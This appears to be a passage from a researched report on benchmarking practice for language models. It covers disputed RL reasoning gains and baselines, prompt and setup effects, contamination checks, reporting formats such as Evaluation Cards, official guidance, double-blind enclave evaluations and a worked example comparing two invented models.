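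The last row, Alibaba's own assistant version, is the retest's evidence for the claim that ordinary instruction tuning still beats RL. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this version among models that have already had RL training, and it scored lower than Oat-Zero on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. A better example of successful RL is Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general model Qwen2.5-7B. It raised the score on AIME 2025 from 0.0% to 15.7% and beat Alibaba's assistant version of that model on five of the six tests.

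The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up best. OpenThinker, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, up from 12.3% and 7.3%. Its successor, OpenThinker2, reached 53.0% and 41.0% but scored lower than OpenThinker on MATH500, 81.6% against 88.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that OpenThinker2 did worse than OpenThinker on the tests missing from its announcement. These results don't show that fine-tuning is a better method than RL in general, because the fine-tuned models learned from a much stronger model's solutions, while the RL models mostly had to find their own.

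A gain that survives a rerun of the baseline can still depend on how many attempts each model gets. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt, but by only 0.6 when one correct answer in five attempts was enough, and by 0.2 with ten attempts. RL had apparently made the model more likely to find answers that it could already find occasionally. That is useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it is different from solving new problems. On the same test, the lead of the fine-tuned model s1.1-7B grew with more attempts, from 5.7 points to 13.5.

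### Seven popular papers

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven RL papers that had drawn wide attention on social media. Some reported that models improved with a single training example, or with rewards based on their own confidence. The three compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the official Qwen figures or with the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu had co-supervised. They did not run any models.

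The researchers found that most of the papers had reported starting scores well below other measurements of the same models. In several papers, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did elsewhere. The researchers suspected poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and prompts without solved examples. They argued that if better settings alone could produce the same improvement, reinforcement learning may mostly have taught the model to cope with the test format.

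*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarizes the individual complaints secondhand. In one paper, for example, the untrained model reportedly did badly on GSM8K because it did not follow the requested answer format, but beat the trained model with the usual format.

The critics acknowledged that part of this comparison was uneven. Some official Qwen scores came from prompts with solved examples, while the trained models' prompts had none. The critics still considered the comparison reasonable, because examples are easy to add and a claim of better reasoning should at least hold up against a baseline that uses them.

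### How much did random rewards help?

The best-known of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RL method called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training favors those with above-average rewards. Normally an answer earns a reward for being correct. In one experiment, each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward whether or not it was correct, and the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 49.4% to 70.8%.

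The retest had measured 64.3% for the same untrained model on the same 500 problems. Subtracting that from the trained models' scores gives much smaller gains:

| What earned a reward | Reported gain | Final score | Final score minus 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
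| Chance | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

The last column looks like a correction, but it subtracts scores from two different setups. For random rewards, one of the four scores that a proper comparison needs is missing:

| | Setup in *Spurious Rewards* | Setup in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.4 | 64.3 |
| Model trained with random rewards | 70.8 | Unknown |

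If the retest's setup adds 14.9 points to both models' scores, the trained model's missing score is 85.7% and the gain from training is still 21.4 points. If the setup helps only the untrained model, the missing score is 70.8% and the gain is 6.5 points. The critics' subtraction is therefore right only if the retest's setup would add nothing to the trained model's score.

In an online discussion of the critique, a reader objected that the results were equally consistent with a better evaluation setup adding about 15 points to every score. The reader also doubted the 64.3% figure, since Alibaba had reported only 55.4% for the same model.

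The critics answered that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH test, whereas the disputed ones were for the 500-problem version, on which two other papers had also measured about 64%. They agreed that someone should ideally retest all the models under one setup, but as far as they knew, the trained models from the papers had not been released. Their main point was that a higher score doesn't show that RL improved reasoning if different settings can also raise the score. The reader took the critique to mean only that the papers had too little evidence for their conclusions. A comparison of published numbers can't show that the conclusions were wrong.

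### What the authors' own experiments add

Shao and colleagues came closest to a reply in an appendix to the full paper in June 2025. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers the software could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The one Hochlehnert and colleagues used | 61.6% | 93.1% |
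| The one from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The prompt alone accounts for about 12 of the 15 points between the two baselines. The low baseline came from the prompt that the model's own developer supplies, so it was not simply a mistake, but it was a poor estimate of what the untrained model could do. Placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards.

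The appendix also reports training runs under each prompt. Models trained with Qwen's default, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended at similar scores, although they had started up to 14 points apart. If random rewards again led to about 70.8%, the gain with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt would be 7.6 points. This comparison uses the same prompt before and after training, and it supports the critics' smaller estimate. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, calls the results robust across prompts. Training may produce a gain with each prompt, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which prompt is used.

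Random rewards can help because of habits the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers. Making it begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

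Shao and colleagues trace the change to clipping, a rule in GRPO that discourages an update from moving a token's probability by more than 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% never reaches its limit, which would be 102%. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards did not meaningfully improve results on average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that GRPO favors choices that were already likely, but in their experiments random rewards could lower a model's score considerably as well as raise it.

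In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still report the 21.4-point gain but write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They and their critics now largely agree on this. Random rewards also did little for the Llama and OLMo models they tested, and the Qwen models' gains from faulty rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

### Do other retests agree?

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested seven RL-trained models, averaging 32 single attempts per problem with the same prompts, budget and marking. Three of the models also appear in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so their AIME 2024 scores can be compared:

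| Model | Developer's score | Hochlehnert et al., ten runs | Tu et al., 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The two retests are within about 3 points of each other and below the developer's score every time, so it is unlikely that either one simply used a bad setup. Open-RS3's 46.7% equals 14 right answers out of 30, so it may come from a single run. But it is 17 points above the first retest's average, where the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

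The rest of the results are less one-sided. Six of the 14 published scores that Tu and colleagues compared with their own were lower. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models had a published score 8.7 points higher than in the retest on Minerva and 6.4 points lower on AMC 2023. On AIME 2024, however, developers' scores were higher than the retest scores for six of the seven models.

Tu and colleagues warn that some of these gaps mix different measures, such as single attempts and averages of many. The comparison also covers only trained models, so it shows how much their scores depend on the setup but not how much of each gain over the starting model survives. To find that out, a tester has to run the trained model and its starting model with the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues recommend repeating this with several different numbers of attempts.

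Researchers also looked for signs that Qwen models had seen the test problems in training. Given only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 58.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a small Llama 3 model. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the Qwen model, the Qwen model scored zero. That zero is weak evidence, because the model solves few of those problems even when given the full text. The 58.0% is stronger evidence, because it is close to the model's 64.3% in the retest with complete problems. A gain on MATH-500 could therefore come partly from better recall of problems seen in training.

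In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several models and kinds of task to test when surprising claims about RL hold, such as that one training example is as good as a whole dataset, or that rewards need not be accurate. Many of these results appeared only when the model already had a high pass@k on the task before RL training. On harder tasks, the models learned little from these shortcuts, while standard RL still worked. Researchers can check whether a model meets this condition by measuring its pass@k before training.

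### How to reproduce a baseline

These cases suggest a procedure for using an existing model as a baseline. Suppose a team has a new reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and plans to report results on MATH-500.

1. **Match a trusted score.** The team downloads the official model and picks a published result with public code and prompts, such as the retest's 64.3%. It runs that code unchanged. The problems are the same, so only the variation between runs should separate the two results. The retest's standard deviation was 0.5 points, so 64% or 65% is a match, while 60% means that something is wrong.
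2. **Change one thing at a time.** If the team prefers its own setup, it switches the prompt first and reruns the test, then does the same for the sampling settings, the output limit and the marking code. A drop of 12 points after the first switch would identify the prompt as the problem. Changing everything at once would leave the team with 49% and no explanation.
3. **Test the trained model in the same setups.** This fills in all four cells of the table above. If the gain is 21 points in one setup and 7 in the other, the team should not report only the 21.
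4. **Tune both models equally.** The baseline gets as many trials as the new model, on problems outside the test, as in the experiment by Melis and colleagues.
5. **Train a control.** The team trains another copy of the baseline in the same way but with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, which is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the full 29.1.
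6. **Try newer problems and another model family.** A method that helps only Qwen models on old tests may be bringing out habits or memories peculiar to them.

If the baseline is another team's training method, the safest start is to test the model that team released. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single example, following an earlier paper but leaving out one part of its training objective. In their tests, their model scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the earlier team's released model scored 71.2%. From a starting score of 41.6%, the gains were 13.2 and 29.6 points. Without the released model, the smaller gain could have been mistaken for a failure of the earlier team's method. Narang and colleagues addressed the same risk by asking the inventors of 12 techniques to check their code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

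## Which reporting practices make comparisons fairer?

A team can rerun a baseline properly only if the original testers published how they ran it, and many do not. Publishing the setup is one of eight practices that would make comparisons fairer. Each deals with one fault and leaves others in place:

| Practice | Fault it addresses | What it cannot fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the setup | Readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable | A setup that favors one model | A page or two of text, and perhaps a trade secret |
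| Mark copied scores | Scores from different setups look alike in a table | The difference between the setups | Almost nothing |
| Rerun every model under one setup | The setup varies along with the model | A shared setup that suits one model better | Computation and staff time for each rival |
| Tune every model equally | Developers put more work into their own model | What developers already know about their model | Extra trials, and separate questions for them |
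| Show tokens, time and money beside scores | Extra computation looks like extra ability | Disagreement about which budget matters | Little, since the software already counts tokens |
| Give error bars | A lucky result looks like a real lead | Bias that affects every run alike | More runs or more questions |
| Release answers and logs | Outsiders can't check the marking | Choices that testers made before the runs | Storage, and exposure of the questions |
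| Let outsiders test | Developers test their own models | Outsiders' mistakes | Money, and access to closed models |

### What outsiders can do with published answers

Publishing individual questions and answers along with scores helps other researchers find faults in a comparison. Two runs can differ even when both follow the same published recipe. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks with HELM's own recipes and, because HELM publishes this data, could compare the results with the official ones question by question. On a benchmark about matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On a reasoning test, the official record for Pythia, an older open model, contained only empty replies and a score of zero, while the rerun produced real text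 and a low score above zero.

Published answers also let others recompute a score after someone finds faulty tasks, if they know which tasks those are. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI found about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set to be broken and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. But OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so anyone who wants to rank models on the sound tasks has to repeat the audit. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with the results of such audits, the unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

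If evaluators publish their test questions, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. Evaluators who withhold the text of the questions can still number them and publish which ones each model got right, which is enough for a paired comparison of two models.

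Reporting results for each question also allows better error bars. NIST's AI 800-3 applied a statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty of the scores more precisely than the usual methods. It needs the results for each question but no extra test runs.

Costs are easy to publish and can show differences between systems with the same accuracy. On CocoaBench, an agent benchmark in the collection that Batzner and colleagues maintain, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and faster.

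### Shared libraries and a shared record

Evaluation libraries such as lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect store each benchmark's prompt template, default settings and scoring rule, so testers don't have to copy a setup by hand. This removes many accidental differences, but only when testers use the same library, version and options, as the three versions of MMLU showed.

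These libraries also save their results in incompatible formats. Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever as a common format. Each test run gets a record with fields for who ran the test, which service ran the model, the sampling settings, and the scores and what they mean. The record can also hold every prompt and answer. Conversion software fills in the fields from the logs of all three libraries, so testers have little extra work. By May 2026 the public collection held more than 200,000 results.

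The collection's field for what a score means matters because many papers would use the same name for different measures. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard set of texts if the software averages over tokens and 8.79 if it averages over words, and many papers would call either number "perplexity". When results conflict, the collection keeps both, as with the two MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B.

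A reporting format cannot recover settings that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues collect results from 31 formats. On average, weighting each format equally, the temperature field was filled in 23% of the time, the output limit 23% and the service that ran the model 27%.

Where the settings are available, reusing the collection's results can save a lot of money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra costs of agent tests, reasoning models and repeated attempts.

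### Evaluation Cards

Most readers will not search through thousands of such records. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, are web pages that combine them with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Software prepares the pages automatically and adds four kinds of warning or label:

| Label | What the software checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and output limit, and for agents also the scaffold, test plan and limits | Random seed and hardware |
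| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark have content | Whether the benchmark is any good |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | False statements about that relationship |
| Comparability | Whether scores for one model on one test differ by more than 5% | Differences due to chance |

Readers can choose a technical view that lists the missing settings or a plain-language summary. The summary for a missing setting reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

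Of the collection's 5,079 MMLU-Pro results from eight organizations, 4,975 (98%) lacked the temperature, the output limit or both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that these results lack the settings needed to verify them independently. The benchmark itself was well documented, with 26 of the 28 fields filled in, so the gap is in how people report their runs.

Some of the omissions may be harmless. A tester who compares the probabilities of the answer options needs neither a temperature nor an output limit, and many closed models don't accept a temperature. A tester may also have published the settings where the importing software did not read them. But the 104 results that passed could still lack the prompt or the marking rule.

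The cards also show large disagreements between reported scores. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, so these may not be scores for the same model. A reader who saw only one score might not think to check which size was tested.

The reporting gap is more serious for agents. None of the agent results in the collection came with both the test plan and the run limits, although step and token limits can determine which agent wins.

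### Seven rules for release reports

Türkoğlu, whose audit found that only eight of 40 technical reports had rerun all their comparison models, proposes seven rules for developers. Five correspond to items in the audit, and Türkoğlu applied them to two of the reports, on the open models OLMoE and Mistral 7B:

| Rule | OLMoE | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model with and without each new part, or say that nobody did | Met | Not met |
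| Report more than one run, or say that there was only one | Not met | Not met |
| Rerun rivals under one setup and mark copied scores | Met | Met |
| Make the model available to outsiders and report their tests | Not met | Met |
| Give the training data mixture, number of tokens and computation | Met | Not met |

Under the other two rules, developers should separate the parts they invented from those they adopted, and describe how their code differs from the most similar public model. No report in the audit met more than three of the five measured rules, and 24 met none.

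Several rules let a developer admit an omission instead of doing the work. Admitting it requires no computation, but Türkoğlu points out that a claim marked as untested looks weaker than the same claim without the label. Unless everyone has to follow the rules, a developer that does may therefore seem to have a worse model than a rival that doesn't disclose its omissions.

The rules also don't cover tuning effort. OLMoE's developers met the third rule by running every evaluation themselves with five solved examples in the prompt, but the rules don't require developers to report how much work went into choosing that prompt.

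### What official guidance says

The NIST draft mentioned at the start covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and the agency took comments until March 31, 2026. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal alongside accuracy.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its own guide in July. According to the guide, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and sampling settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators should keep the logs of both the tested model and any judge model, and record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings.

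To keep tuning fair, the guide suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five questions to examine closely, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back for the final score. On a small benchmark, this makes the final score much less precise. Scoring on a quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, about 50, would double the standard error of an 80% score from 2.8 points to 5.7. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more. For a test as small as GPQA-Diamond, it would make more sense to tune on similar questions from elsewhere.

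The Network's guide does not cover agent tests or the interpretation of results. It therefore gives evaluators the least help with agent comparisons, where setups vary most. It also does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

### Who runs outside tests, and who pays?

An independent leaderboard can use the same setup for every model and publish it. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes its general test settings, its prompt templates, the patterns it uses to extract answers from model outputs, and the instructions for its grading model. Readers can then check whether a pattern misses a certain model's answers.

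Such tests need funding. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) discloses that Stanford produced its leaderboard for long documents with LVMH, the luxury-goods group, using money from a university program for industrial partners. A company that only uses AI, such as LVMH, has little reason to favor one developer. Funding from developers is more awkward, as OpenAI's role in FrontierMath showed, but it can be hard to avoid. One contributor to Evaluation Cards, for example, lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among several funders.

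Governments also pay for tests. NIST has evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose public weights let testers run them without the developers' permission. The agency also has an agreement to support evaluation when federal departments buy AI. In July 2026 it launched a program that grades models on unseen data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The program will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

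Test questions are harder to keep private when the model is closed. An outsider who tests the model through the developer's online interface gives the developer the questions, and has to trust any promise not to store them. If the developer instead hands over the model's weights, it risks losing its most valuable property.

### A test that neither side can see

Google DeepMind tried to avoid both risks in a pilot in August 2026. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

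The model and the questions meet in a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory with a key that the cloud company can't read. The processor also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree to work together. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power.
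2. Both check the signed fingerprint to see which software will handle their data.
3. If necessary, each gives the other a dummy version of its model or test, so that both can write code that fits.
4. Each uploads its secret material and code. Either may hide parts of the code, but software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
5. Both approve the code. The enclave runs it and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

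The nonprofit AVERI used this procedure to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content. In an earlier trial in 2024, the British institute and Anthropic used five questions and GPT-2, an old public model, so there was little to protect.

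The pilot did not fully achieve the protection it was designed for. Rewriting Google's software with only open components would have taken too much work, so nobody could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends.

The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the encryption. They have not yet tried linking many machines, which the largest models would need.

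The pilot covered one model and produced no published scores, so it shows that testing with hidden questions is possible but not how it would affect a ranking. A comparison would require rival developers to submit their models to the same hidden questions, and any of them could refuse. Hidden questions also don't ensure that the models are tested with fair settings.

### A complete record for two models

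Suppose that an independent laboratory compares two invented models, Alder and Birch, on an invented benchmark of 200 software repairs. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | October 12, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| Tester and funding | Independent laboratory, foundation grant | Same |
| Source of the score | Measured by the tester, November 3–5 | Same |
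| Benchmark | Version 2.1, all 200 tasks | Same |
| Access | Developer's own interface | Developer's own interface |
| Scaffold and tools | Simple loop 1.4 with command line and file editor | Same |
| Internet access | Off | Off |
| Prompt | Best of 10 trials on 40 other tasks | Best of 10 trials on the same 40 tasks |
| Temperature and top-p | Developer's defaults | Developer's defaults |
| Reasoning effort | High | High |
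| Earlier reasoning sent back | Yes | Yes |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens, history kept in full | Same |
| **Output limit per reply** | **64,000 tokens** | **16,000 tokens (interface's default)** |
| Step and time limits | 200 steps, 4 hours | Same |
| Computer for each task | 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory | Same |
| Attempts | 3 per task, 600 in all | Same |
| Failed requests | Up to 3 retries; no errors left | Same |
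| Fallback to another model | None | None |
| Marking | The benchmark's tests, no judge model | Same |
| Average use per attempt | 310,000 tokens, $2.90 | 260,000 tokens, $3.20 |
| Attempts cut off by the output limit | 3 | 45 |
| Average score | 64.0% | 58.0% |
| Standard error | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Lead, from paired results | 6.0 points, standard error 2.1 | – |
| Published results | Logs and marks for all attempts | Same |

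Alder's lead is almost three standard errors, so a table with only scores and error bars would make it look secure. The record shows that the laboratory set an output limit for Alder but forgot to set one for Birch. The scaffold ends an attempt when a reply is cut off, and all 45 of Birch's attempts that ended this way failed.

The record also lets readers estimate how much the limit lowered Birch's score. Birch passed 348 of its 600 attempts, and the limit interrupted 45. If Birch had passed those 45 at the same rate as the other 555, it would have scored 62.7%, and Alder's lead would have been 1.3 points. If it had passed all 45, it would have scored 65.5% and beaten Alder. Without the limit, Birch would probably have scored below 62.7%, because attempts with very long replies tend to be on harder tasks.

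The laboratory should settle the question by running Birch again with the higher limit, which would cost about $1,920. Repeating only the 45 interrupted attempts would cost $144, but it would give Birch a second chance at those failures and not at its other failures.

Software that only checks whether every field has content would pass this record. Someone still has to compare the two columns.

### Do these practices work?

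Türkoğlu offers no evidence that the seven rules improve reports. A good test would compare papers published before and after a journal or leaderboard required such rules, and count how often outsiders could reproduce the scores.

Much of the other evidence is indirect. Public code and model answers have helped people find faults, including the differing MMLU scores of 2023 and Pythia's empty replies. That is a good reason to publish code and answers, but it doesn't show that testers who publish them make fewer mistakes.

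Voluntary rules have also seen little adoption. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation evaluators have to fill in by hand has not caught on widely. The field on their cards for a link to a plan written before the test was empty for all 635 benchmarks. In Türkoğlu's sample, none of the 26 reports from 2024 or later described more than one training run. Converting logs automatically looks more promising because it requires less work from testers.

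Disclosure may have little effect on how people use a score. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it still reported the model's SWE-bench Pro result, with an asterisk and a note about evidence of memorization. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private coding benchmark that outsiders can't check, and gave no scores on it for other companies' models.

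Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when the score only measures how many documentation fields are filled in. They therefore give no grades or pass marks, though they acknowledge that this won't entirely prevent the misreading.
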